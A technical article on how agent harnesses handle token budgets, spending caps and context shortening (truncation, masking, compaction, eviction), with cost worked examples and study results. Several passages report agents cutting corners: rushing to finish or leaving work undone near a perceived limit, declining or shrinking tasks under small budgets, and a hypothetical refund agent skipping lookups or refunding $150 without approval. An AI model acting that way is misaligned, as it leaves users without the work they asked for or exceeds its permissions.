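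The opposite mistake, lowering the remainder while still sending the full history, counts the same tokens twice and makes the agent stop too early. After the first turn in the example, the server and the harness might each subtract 5,000, leaving the marker near 90,000 instead of 95,000. The gap grows with every turn. Changing the remainder on each request also causes cache misses. Anthropic therefore recommends setting the budget once and letting the server keep count unless the harness has rewritten the history.

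A task budget doesn't stop the run. The model may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. Developers can enforce a separate limit on the length of each response, but that limit doesn't cover the whole run.

Anthropic warns that a budget that is clearly too small can make the model decline the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop with a partial result. Its example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the service accepts, for several hours of coding. Declining may be reasonable with so small a budget, but no software would have stopped the model if it had continued. Anthropic advises developers to record how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget at the 99th percentile of that usage. This is much more generous than the 75th percentile that Gao and Peng recommended for turns, although theirs was a hard limit.

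### Spending caps that pause the run

Anthropic also offers an enforced cap on what a session can spend, for agents that run on its servers. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates the cap with an agent that researches a software market and writes a brief. The platform adds up the price of all the tokens the session uses, including those used by any sub-agents. It checks the total between requests to the model, so the request that takes the total over the cap still finishes.

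In the demonstration, the cap was $0.10 and the session paused at $0.12. By then the agent had made 11 tool calls and written nothing for the user. The pause preserved its files and conversation. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed without a new message and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83. A developer can change the cap at any time, but can't set it below the amount already spent or add one to a session that started without one.

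Avilla doesn't mention telling the model about the cap. A model that saw a countdown might have written a short brief from its first few searches. If someone is available to approve more spending, the session cap would be the better choice, since the agent doesn't have to compromise on the work. Otherwise, a visible budget gives the agent a chance to leave something usable.

### Finishing early near a perceived limit

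Models can also react to a limit that nobody has announced. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model, running in the company's coding agent, Devin, began to summarise its progress and rush to finish the task as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work unfinished with plenty of room left, a behaviour Cognition called "context anxiety". Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

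Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't prevent it, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It also enabled the model's million-token window while having the harness cap usage at 200,000 tokens, which hid the real limit from the model. The model then behaved normally, apparently because it estimated that it had much more room left. Cognition published no figures on the size of the effect.

There is little controlled evidence on Sonnet 4.5. In *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?*, a one-person experiment from 2026, the model received 250 requests covering five short tasks, such as fixing bugs and answering questions from documents. When told in the prompt that about 500 tokens remained, the model answered every request correctly, as it did with no stated budget. With a hidden limit of 250 tokens, the service cut off 82% of the answers, and only 56% counted as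 correct.

The author concludes that telling the model about a constraint works better than a hard cap. But the stated budget was twice as large as the hidden one, and nothing enforced it, so a 700-token answer would still have passed. The experiment also scored answers by matching patterns in the text and involved no real tool use. The results suggest that mentioning a small budget needn't ruin short tasks, but they provide little evidence about an agent that is hours into a job.

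*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem more systematically and found that leading reasoning models sometimes fail on problems they can solve, partly because they misjudge how many tokens the solution will take. In Cognition's account, the model instead misjudged how many tokens it had left, but either error can make a model give up too soon. Models can also learn strategies that avoid this, which suggests that the behaviour comes from training and is not a fixed property of language models.

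Some later models still act as if they had less room than they do. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let models decide when to compact their history by replacing older turns with a summary. When told to consider this only after 85% of the context budget was in use, most models waited until they were close to that point. Without the instruction, the median first compaction came at 29% of a 128,000-token budget for Kimi, 16% of the same budget for Claude Opus, and 40% of a 256,000-token budget for DeepSeek. The instruction affected GPT less.

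These figures measure early summarising, not task abandonment. Summarising early can also save money. With a 32,000-token budget, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own history. The results show that a plain instruction can change the timing a great deal, whereas Cognition had difficulty with Sonnet 4.5.

An agent can also finish early for reasons unrelated to a limit. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many runs used their entire budget of 5 million tokens, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared its task complete early. In one run, it opened an input file, and the tool returned only part of the file with a warning that it was too long to return in full. The agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A model that thinks it is finished after seeing part of the input is making a different mistake from one that thinks it is running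 out of room, and a larger budget wouldn't correct the first mistake.

### When a countdown can help

An agent may do better if it knows its limit, but that depends on whether the count is accurate, whether the model can estimate how much work remains, and whether it knows what to leave out when the budget is too small for everything.

A harness can usually get the count right. The visible limit probably helped because the tracker counted tool calls exactly, and the perceived limit probably hurt because Sonnet 4.5 relied on its own estimate. Models that keep their own count can err in either direction. Cognition saw one underestimate the tokens it had left, while Liu and colleagues report that models often underestimate how much they have used. With task budgets, software can also miscount if the server and the harness both subtract the same tokens. Even an exact count can mislead the model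 if another limit will stop the run first.

Models are much less reliable at estimating the remaining work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict, at each step of a task, a range for the budget they still needed, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at these predictions (a correlation of about 0.35). All tended to be too optimistic and kept working on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stopping when a model raised an alert saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, and training improved the alerts.

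This optimism may be compatible with the reports of models giving up too soon, since the studies used different tasks and models, and a model that estimates badly may err in both directions. An overly optimistic agent will start work it cannot finish, even when it can see an accurate countdown.

The tracker avoids much of this difficulty because its advice depends only on the share of the budget left. An agent with 20% of its searches remaining can switch to one focused query without knowing how many more it needs. Some tasks also make the estimate easy. If the refund agent has 17 complaints left and needs about two turns for each, it can work out that 20 turns won't be enough. An agent asked to "improve this codebase" has no similar count from which to estimate the turns it needs.

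Agents depend heavily on instructions to know what to leave out. *CodeClash* tells its agents which work they can safely leave unfinished, and the tracker provides instructions for narrowing a search. In Cognition's account, the model chose its own shortcuts and sometimes left the task incomplete.

If the refund agent has five turns left and 12 complaints to handle, it should process the ones it can and list the rest for the employee. But it might instead save turns by skipping the order lookups or issuing a $150 refund without asking first. The τ²-bench results suggest that a countdown needn't make a customer-service agent worse overall, but an average success rate doesn't show which steps the agent skipped when it failed. An operator who shows the agent a countdown should therefore specify which steps it must never skip to save turns.

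## Methods for shortening the history

When the next prompt would exceed the context cap, the harness has to leave something out. The main methods differ in when they act and what they remove:

| Method | When it acts | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last turns | The prompt would exceed the cap, or the run has more than *N* turns | The system prompt and the newest turns | Everything older, including the user's messages |
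| Keep the first and the last turns | As above | The system prompt, the opening message and the newest turns | The middle of the run |
| Observation masking | A tool result is more than *M* turns old | All messages and tool calls, and the newest *M* results | Older results, with a placeholder in their place |
| Compaction | The history reaches a set share of the window or a set number of turns | The opening messages, a summary and the newest turns | The original text of older turns |
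| Structured eviction | The prompt exceeds a token budget | User messages, unfinished work and findings still in use | Finished actions first, because their effects are saved elsewhere |

### Dropping the oldest turns

Truncating the history to its most recent turns takes only a few lines of code. Before each model call, the harness counts the tokens in the prompt and deletes the oldest unprotected messages or turns, one at a time, until the rest fits.

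Suppose the refund agent has a cap of 32,200 tokens and the harness protects only the system prompt. Call 16 just fits, at 2,200 + 15 × 2,000 = 32,200 tokens. Call 17 would need 34,200, so the harness deletes the employee's message. That frees only 200 tokens, so it also deletes turn 1. This leaves the system prompt and turns 2 to 16, or 32,000 tokens. Each later call loses one more turn. If the agent issued a refund in turn 3, the record of it is still in the history at call 18 but not at call 19.

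The first 16 calls read 275,200 tokens and the other 24 read 32,000 each, so the input for the run is

$$275{,}200+24\times 32{,}000=1{,}043{,}200.$$

This is about 37% less than the 1,648,000 tokens used without a cap. But from call 17 on, the agent has a refund tool and a refund policy without an instruction to ask before refunding more than $100.

Protecting the employee's message as well would add 200 tokens to each of the last 24 calls, or 4,800 in total, which is less than half a percent. The harness would then keep the first and last turns. This works if the employee says everything important at the start, but a correction sent during turn 8, in the middle of the run, would be dropped along with the turns around it.

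### Removing a call together with its result

The harness has to remove a tool call and its result together, whichever turns it drops. Each result carries the identifier of its call, and providers' interfaces generally reject a request that contains only one of the two. Keeping only one would also mislead the model. A refund call with no result looks unfinished, so the model might issue the refund again. If only a result reading "success" remains, the model can't tell from it which customer received the money.

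*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that avoids splitting these pairs. It keeps the newest five tool results and deletes each older one, along with the model's message just before it if that message is a tool call. It never deletes user messages, so the employee's sentence about $100 would remain.

The procedure assumes one tool call per response. Suppose the refund agent's model requests ten lookups in one response and then makes two single calls. The history now holds twelve results, so the procedure must delete seven. It would delete the first response and seven of its ten results, leaving three results without a matching call. A harness that allows parallel calls should therefore delete whole turns.

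### Masking old results

Observation masking avoids the pairing problem because it leaves both parts in place and empties only the result. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, define it with a window of *M* turns. At turn *t*, the model sees the result $o_i$ of an earlier turn *i* as

$$o_i'=\begin{cases}\text{a placeholder} & \text{if } i<t-M,\\ o_i & \text{if } i\ge t-M.\end{cases}$$

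The placeholder is a short text stating, for example, that the harness has omitted eight lines. All of the model's reasoning and tool calls remain in the history.

For the refund agent, with a window of 10 turns and placeholders of 20 tokens, each masked turn shrinks from 2,000 tokens to 320. The agent then reads 917,200 tokens over 40 calls, fewer than under the cap. The last prompt has 31,480 tokens and still contains the employee's message and every refund request. The history keeps growing by 320 tokens per turn, though, and would pass 32,200 tokens at call 43, so masking only postpones the point at which the harness has to remove something else.

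The wording of the placeholder may affect what the agent does next. *TurnCost*, the study of what drives the cost of coding agents, examined overlong tool results that the harness had cut. When the notice of the cut included advice on narrowing the query, the agent narrowed it in its next action 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the notice had no such advice. The comparison is observational and concerns new results, but a placeholder for an old result could include similar advice.

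### Compaction

Compaction usually takes an extra model call to write the summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues trigger it by counting turns:

1. The harness lets 31 turns accumulate after the last summary.
2. It sends the previous summary and the oldest 21 of those turns to a model, with instructions to summarise them.
3. It builds a new history from the system prompt, the user's message, the new summary and the last 10 turns in full.

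Each new summary absorbs the previous one, which keeps the history bounded. But a fact from turn 1 is lost if any rewrite omits it, and a summary can also introduce false statements.

Many harnesses instead trigger compaction when the context window is a set percentage full, often between 70% and 90%, according to *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026). With a 200,000-token window and an 80% trigger, the refund agent would first compact its history at call 80, so a 40-call run would gain nothing from compaction.

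### Masking compared with summarising

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking and summarising in SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 turns. Both methods left the last 10 turns intact. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it responds.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
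|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods cut the cost by about half in most configurations. Each solve rate has an uncertainty of 3 to 4 points, so the methods are hard to tell apart in the first four configurations. Gemini with thinking, however, lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries, and both losses were statistically significant. The paper's general conclusion that neither method significantly reduces success doesn't hold for that model.

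Masking does well here because tool results make up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. The calls that generate summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost, and runs with summaries tended to be longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, for example, averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. By contrast, masking lengthened the runs of Qwen3-32B without thinking, and summaries were cheaper for that model.

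The window needs tuning for each harness. In OpenHands, another coding agent, masking performed far worse than summaries with a 10-turn window but matched them with a 58-turn window. One likely reason is that OpenHands keeps failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, where they take up turns in the window, while SWE-agent removes them.

The two methods also combine well. A hybrid that masked old results from the start and summarised only when a run became very long cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone, though the test covered only 50 tasks. When the hybrid summarised after 31 turns, as early as summarising alone did, it lost this advantage, partly because it disrupted the cache too often.

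### Evicting what the environment already holds

Recency is a crude guide to importance. Semenov and Dorofeev's alternative, Context Window Lifecycle, starts by removing what the agent can recover from its environment. For example, a coding agent that has edited a file doesn't need the text of the edit in its history, because the edit is in the file.

The agent provides the structure itself. It uses a dedicated tool to mark the beginning and end of each episode of work and labels the episode as exploration or action. For an action, it lists the explorations that the action relies on. When an exploration ends, the agent writes a short description of what it learned. The harness counts the tokens after every turn and, if the total exceeds the budget, proceeds as follows:

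1. It picks the oldest finished action episode. If no action episodes are left to remove, it picks the oldest finished exploration.
2. It strips the episode in stages. The agent's reasoning goes first (for explorations only), then search results and directory listings, then file contents and command output, and finally the whole episode.
3. It recounts after each stage and stops as soon as the prompt fits.

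The harness keeps an exploration as long as any action that relied on it remains in the history. It never removes the system prompt, the user's messages or an unfinished episode, and if the prompt still doesn't fit, it reports the problem. The procedure needs no model call, but it depends on the agent's labels, so if the agent fails to list an exploration, the harness may remove information the agent still needs.

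In the refund agent, this rule would keep the sentence about $100 but could remove the refunds before the order lookups. The shop's database still records who has been paid, but the model gets that record only if it looks up the order again. The rule was designed for file edits, which are usually harmless to repeat. It is riskier for payments because repeating a refund can pay a customer twice.

Semenov and Dorofeev tested the method with GPT-5.4 by running whole benchmarks in one continuous session under a budget of 80,000 tokens. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent solved 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when every task had a fresh session. Results on three other benchmarks also stayed within 3 points. But the tasks were independent, so the agent didn't need the earlier ones that the harness evicted, and plain truncation might have done as well.

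A small case study is more relevant, because it used three real codebases in which later tasks built on earlier ones. Structured eviction cost 23% less than compaction. In the Linux kernel, the agent using compaction had to rediscover details of a function it had written one task earlier. The agent using structured eviction got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator and needed human help. Each method ran only once per codebase.

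### When a shorter history makes a better agent

Shortening the history can improve an agent's work as well as lower its cost, because models don't use all parts of a long context equally well. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested seven models on 15 kinds of office task, such as compiling an exam timetable from emails and course pages. It kept the instructions the same and increased the material in the environment from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

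| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Some of the failures look like lapses of attention. In one run, the agent found a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46. In another, it fetched the first 100 products in a shop of more than 200, found no match, and concluded that none existed. Other factors also contribute to the decline, since a larger environment takes more work to search, and the harness cut off the oldest text when a run outgrew a model's context window. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may perform better.

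At 128,000 tokens, clearing old tool results raised accuracy by only one to three points for the three models tested, which is one or two tasks out of 75. Compaction changed it by −2.7 to +2.7 points. These small effects suggest that long contexts were not the whole problem. Keeping bulky results out of the history was more effective. When the models could write programs that called the tools and returned only the final output, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%.

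Lodha and colleagues found much larger gains from deletion in a single Microsoft workflow. GPT-5 had to split 50 hotel bills into individual expenses in the company's accounting software until $0.00 remained. Averaged over five runs, it completed 71.0% of the tasks with the full history, 79.0% with only the last five tool calls and their results, and 91.6% with those plus a short summary of recently deleted messages.

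The kinds of failure explain part of the improvement. With the full history, 34 of 73 failures came from the agent acting on an outdated view of the form. Keeping only five calls reduced these to 6, but runs that stopped too early rose from 9 to 18. With the summary, only 3 runs stopped early. It isn't obvious why such a short summary was enough, because the published procedure summarises only the last three deleted messages. On a 23-line bill, that covers very little of the earlier work, unless older summaries also stay in the history.

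This workflow suits truncation unusually well because every tool result contains a complete snapshot of the form, so each new one makes the earlier ones obsolete. The refund agent's results don't replace each other this way. For example, an order record from turn 20 contains nothing about a refund to a different customer in turn 3.

Truncation also cut reported token use by 64%, from 1,480,996 to 535,274. Lodha and colleagues describe these figures as totals for all 50 tasks, but they are more likely averages per task, because totals would mean only about 50 output tokens per task, too few for dozens of tool calls. The percentage is the same either way, but it measures token use before any discount for caching.

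### What shortening saves once caching is counted

When the capped refund agent drops turn 2, everything after the system prompt moves forward and no longer matches the cache, so the provider must reprocess about 30,000 tokens on that call and every later one. The table shows the cost of 40 calls at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, assuming every unchanged prefix comes from the cache.

| Policy | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
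|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1,648,000 | $6.59 | $0.71 |
| Drop one turn at a time at the cap | 1,043,200 | $4.17 | $3.82 |
| Mask results older than 10 turns | 917,200 | $3.67 | $3.08 |
| Cut to the last five turns at the cap | 790,000 | $3.16 | $0.66 |

With caching, dropping one turn at a time costs more than five times as much as keeping the full history, although the model reads 37% less. Part of the extra cost is the surcharge for writing to the cache. If the harness stopped caching the changing part of the prompt, the cost would still be about $3.10.

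The policy in the last row keeps the employee's message and makes only three large cuts, at calls 17, 28 and 39. Between cuts the history only grows at the end, so the cache keeps working. But each cut leaves the model just five turns of history, and the refund from turn 3 drops out at call 17 instead of call 19.

Repeated text is cheap, but it adds up in very long runs. The refund agent's calls with a full history become more expensive than its truncated calls after about 350 turns, when the prompt passes 700,000 tokens. Semenov and Dorofeev found that their 80,000-token budget cut costs by 20% to 70%, possibly for this reason. They attribute the saving to a prefix that stays almost constant, but they also say that every eviction invalidates the cache for all the text that follows.

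*TurnCost* argues more broadly that work on shortening tool results targets the wrong thing. It recalculated the cost of 600 recorded runs by two open models in two coding harnesses. With near-ideal caching, 98.6% of the input tokens came from the cache, so charging full price for them overstated the cost about sevenfold. At 50% cache efficiency, the overstatement fell to a factor of 1.45. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. The most expensive runs had the most turns and the smallest tool results.

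It is easy to read too much into that comparison, because cost is a sum over turns, so a strong link with the number of turns is partly built in. A factor can also account for much of the cost of each run while explaining little of the variation between runs, as rent does for shops that all pay about the same. In the same data, tool results made up 66% to 74% of the growth of the history. *TurnCost* calculates that shrinking every result to a twentieth of its size would save 48% to 60%, if the shrinking itself cost nothing.

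Practical methods saved much less. Shortening only the large results as they arrived, which leaves the cache intact, saved at most 19%. Summarising them with a cheaper model saved about as much as cutting them off with a simple rule. The typical result was only 118 to 286 tokens long, so there was little to remove. The refund agent's results are 1,700 tokens each, and those in Lodha and colleagues' accounting software are 500 to 3,000, so agents like these may save more.

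The savings that Lindenbauer and colleagues measured are hard to carry over to another provider because they depend on how cheaply the unshortened agent could reread its history. An operator should compare the bills for both versions, since the one that uses fewer input tokens can cost more.

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the benchmark's Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000.

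The Standard harness treats all providers' models alike and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which compacts long conversations and preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The gap therefore reflects at least two changes, which ARC Prize didn't test separately.

The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% on Standard and 98.6% on the other setup. At the setting that produced the 99.9%, its Standard score was 54.8%. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, but the gap was at least 35 points at all six settings, which is too consistent to be noise. With reasoning off, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve then, so compaction, or keeping more of the conversation, probably matters a good deal.

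Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, and it published no figure for either change alone. ARC Prize's September account doesn't mention the character limit, so the limit may no longer have applied when Astra was tested.

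TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. This headline comparison was misleading because Astra had played in the adapter and Sol in the Standard harness.

Plain truncation can still work on these games if the agent stores what it learns outside the message history. The Duck, an agent built on a small open model, keeps only the system prompt and recent messages, as the capped refund agent does. It won first place in a 2026 milestone contest run by ARC Prize. It plays by writing Python in a session that stays open, so a variable can remain available after the message that created it is dropped.

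### Shortening by the provider, and models trained for it

Developers no longer have to write these procedures themselves. OpenAI's Responses API offers compaction as a setting and retains the model's reasoning when a request refers to the previous response. Anthropic's API, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, can clear old tool results or old reasoning once the conversation passes a chosen length. It also offers a memory tool that lets the model save notes to files and read them later.

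Using the provider's version can also avoid compatibility problems. With Claude Fable 5.2, a harness that masks old results itself may have to discard the model's later reasoning too, or the request will fail.

A general-purpose summariser may drop details that a particular kind of task needs. ACON, which Lodha and colleagues cite as an alternative to their fixed rule, uses failed runs to develop a guideline for what to keep, then trains a smaller model to compress the history.

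Some developers train the agent's model to work with a shortened history. OpenAI says it trains its models on conversations that software summarises and continues when they grow too long, as happens in its products. Context-Folding, which Semenov and Dorofeev describe, trains the model to shorten its own history. The model opens a separate branch for a subtask, and only the branch's closing message returns to the main conversation. Training penalises the model if the main conversation passes half of its working limit without a branch. The main conversation stays near 8,000 tokens while the agent processes more than 100,000 in total.

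A model that has learned to work with one form of context management may do worse with a similar one. Zeng and colleagues wrote their own version of the feature that lets a model call tools from a program. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 40.0% with it at 128,000 tokens, compared with 49.3% with Anthropic's version. Anthropic hasn't published the details of its version, but Zeng and colleagues think it most likely did better because it is closer to the software Claude was trained with.

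## What happens when dropped facts have to be found again

Reacquisition is the work an agent does to recover facts that the harness removed from its history. If the harness drops the order record from turn 3 and the refund agent needs the delivery date at turn 20, the agent can look up the order again. That takes a tool call and adds another 1,700 tokens to the history, which may cause the harness to drop something else the agent needs later.

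An agent can't recover every lost fact this way. Suppose the refund agent spent turns 5 to 8 searching for an order that the customer had placed under a former surname. The shop's database still holds the order, but only the history recorded the failed searches and why they failed. The agent may have to repeat those searches to relearn this.

A model can also miss a fact that is still in the prompt. The LOCA-bench agent that read a vibration level of 1.61 and later recorded 2.46 may be an example. Keeping more text helps if the harness deleted the fact, but could make the problem worse if the model overlooked it.

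### A planning task with hidden rules

In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Liu (2026) measured reacquisition in a simulated project where an agent has 24 turns to complete ten tasks. Some tasks depend on others, and some need a resource that only one task can use at a time. The agent has three tools for looking up tasks, dependencies and resources, and a fourth for carrying out a task. Liu counts calls to the first three as retrieval and calls to the fourth as execution.

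Attempting a task can reveal a hidden rule, for example that the task will fail a certain number of times before it succeeds. The agent can look up dependencies and resources at any time, but the hidden rules it has discovered appear only in its history.

Liu compared keeping the full history with truncating it to the newest turns. The table shows DeepSeek V4 Flash's averages over ten simulated projects.

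| History shortened by | Tasks completed | Retrieval calls | Execution calls | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shortened | 83% | 22.2 | 17.3 | 22.9 |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 33.3 | 16.4 | 22.8 |
| 5 times | 72% | 55.1 | 16.3 | 23.1 |
| 10 times | 66% | 63.2 | 13.9 | 23.6 |

All of the additional calls were lookups. The increase was already statistically significant at fivefold truncation, but the fall in completed tasks was significant only at tenfold.

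Liu also tested a summary that fit the same budget as the fivefold truncation. A simple program wrote it by listing the facts the agent had observed, without the model's reasoning. With this summary, DeepSeek completed 83% of the tasks and made 19.5 retrieval calls, almost the same as with the full history in that batch (80% and 19.0). The content of the shortened history therefore mattered more than its length, although a summary written by a model might not preserve the facts as well.

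GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of how a success rate can hide extra retrieval. With fivefold truncation, its retrieval calls rose from 21.0 to 63.9, while its completion rate went from 80% to 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten projects are too few to rule out an effect on completion, since the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 21.

Qwen3.7 Plus made only 2.9 more retrieval calls, and its completion rate fell from 75% to 66%. Neither change was significant. Liu suggests that Qwen may guess at missing facts instead of looking them up. If so, a low number of repeated lookups isn't necessarily a good sign.

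### Putting the facts back

To test whether the missing facts caused the extra lookups, Liu added them back in a message at the end of the truncated history. When the message contained the facts the agent could have looked up, DeepSeek's total tool calls fell from 72.9 to 35.8 and its completion rate rose from 66% to 80%. The agent made 38.8 calls with its full history, so the message removed the whole increase from truncation, although Liu describes it as removing about half of the retrieval work.

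When the message contained only the hidden rules and other facts from the history, completion rose to 78%, but the agent still made 69.0 calls, down from 72.9. Liu argues that losing such facts leads the agent to repeat lookups defensively, but this small drop gives that idea little support.

Besides restoring lost facts, the message may have helped by putting them in a convenient list at the end of the prompt. Even with a full history, the agent's calls fell from 38.8 to 32.1 when it received a message about the hidden rules. Liu doesn't report a run with both the full history and a list of the facts available by lookup, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction in calls came from the list itself.

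A second experiment tested whether the content of a summary matters or only its presence. At turn 10, the harness replaced the older history with a short list of facts. The facts that the agent could look up were real in one version, and in the other Liu replaced them with invented facts about tasks and resources that didn't exist. Across 20 projects, DeepSeek averaged 20.4 retrieval calls with the real facts and 31.9 with the invented ones. Without any list it averaged about 27, fewer than with the invented facts. Completion didn't change detectably.

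GPT-5.5 also made more lookups with invented facts than with real ones (27.4 versus 20.1), but it made 29.6 with no list, so invented facts were no worse for that model than none. The effect disappeared for both models when the list was limited to 100 tokens instead of 265. Liu added this comparison after seeing earlier results, and the agent may have just been checking entries that didn't match the project.

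The choice of real facts for the list made little difference. A random selection reduced DeepSeek's lookups by 22.1%, and a selection based on what the agent had looked up again in a recorded run reduced them by 22.4%. In this environment, each fact takes one lookup to recover, so keeping one saves about as much work as keeping another. That wouldn't be true if one fact came from a quick database query and another from an hour-long test.

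### How a context cap uses up the step limit

In Liu's experiment, truncation almost doubled the number of tool calls but barely changed the number of turns. DeepSeek averaged 1.7 calls per turn with the full history and 3.1 with fivefold truncation, so it made many of its repeated lookups in parallel. Liu also checked the runs against a budget of twice the tool calls in a reference solution. All ten full-history runs stayed within this budget, but none of the runs with fivefold or tenfold truncation did. A context cap that adds few turns could therefore still end every run if tool calls are limited.

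If an agent looks up one fact at a time, a context cap uses up turns as well. Suppose that the refund agent needs *m* reference documents in view before it can decide a complaint, such as a price list and a table of delivery delays. Each lookup takes one turn, and the harness keeps the newest *k* turns. Each document then stays in view for *k* further calls, so the agent has to fetch each one once every *k* + 1 turns. The share of turns left for work is

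$$1-\frac{m}{k+1}.$$

The table works this out for four documents, with the same token counts as before.

| Turns kept | Turns of work within 40 steps | Steps needed for 36 turns of work | Input tokens for those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36 | 40 | 1,648,000 |
| 19 | 32 | 48 | 1,549,600 |
| 9 | 24 | 60 | 1,122,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 180 | 1,816,000 |
| 3 | 0 | Never finishes | No limit |

Keeping nine turns reduces the agent's input by about a third, if the step limit allows 60 steps. Keeping four turns makes the agent read more text than it would with the full history. With three turns, it never has all four documents in view at once, so it can't finish the task under any step limit.

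Tuning the step limit or the context cap alone can therefore be misleading. An operator who tests context caps under a limit of 200 steps would find that keeping four turns works, but lowering the limit to 40 would leave most of the complaints unhandled. A step limit based on full-history runs, such as the 75th percentile that Gao and Peng recommend, may also become too low once the harness starts dropping turns.

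Real agents can show a similar pattern. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that drops long tool results but keeps a short form of each call so that the agent can repeat it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the cost of running Kimi K2.6 fell from $0.40 with the full history to $0.24 with a 32,000-token cap and $0.19 with 16,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, the cost rose to $0.25 and the success rate fell from 61% to 50%. With summaries in place of dropped results, the cost at 8,000 tokens was $0.60. Repeated lookups would explain the increases, but GLM 5.1's cost kept falling as the cap shrank, to $0.19 at 8,000 tokens, even as it solved fewer tasks.

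In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents no extra actions for finding dropped facts again. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. For each task, they stopped a successful run partway through and had one of 12 models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish the task from the summary, using no more actions than the original run took from that point. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. When a summary omitted information, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. Some of the failures may be due to the strict budget, because even with its full history an agent won't always finish in the same number of actions.

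### Progress in files and progress in the history

The same benchmark shows how much an agent's success depends on where its progress is stored. The table gives success rates by how far the original run had gone before the interruption. In the last column, the agent received the partly edited code but no summary.

| Progress before the interruption | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, edited files only |
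|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A late interruption hurt the search agent most because its findings existed mainly in the history. The web pages were still available, but the agent had few actions left to find them again. The coding agent's edits were already in the files, so it could succeed fairly often without any summary. When Chen and colleagues gave it the unedited code at the 75% point, it succeeded only 15.6% of the time.

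On much longer tasks, an agent's files can make up for repeated compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in OpenCode on reproducing research papers, writing programs and training small models, with compaction set to begin at different points from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting, even though the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the 160,000-token setting. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper tasks fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at that setting.

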